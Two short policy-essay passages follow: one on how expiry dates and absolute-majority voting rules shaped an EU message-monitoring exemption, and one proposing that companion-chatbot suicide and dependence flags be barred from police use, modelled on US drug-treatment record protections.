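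An expiry date forces politicians to vote again, as the EU exemption shows. Its opponents let it lapse for more than three months and then got encrypted messages excluded. But voting rules can matter as much as the date. In March a simple majority was enough to reject the extension. By July the revived exemption had reached its second reading. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026) explains that rejecting or amending it at that stage took an absolute majority of 360 votes. The 311 members who blocked it in March would have been too few in July. An expiry date gives the most protection when monitoring ends unless a majority votes to continue it.

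For companion chatbots, the most valuable limit would be to keep safety flags out of police databases. US federal rules already protect drug treatment records in a similar way. Prosecutors can't use the records against patients without their consent or a special court order, because people who feared arrest would stay away from clinics. A chatbot law could likewise bar companies from automatically sending suicide and dependence flags to the police, and bar anyone from using those flags to prosecute the user. It would need a narrow exception for threats to kill other people.
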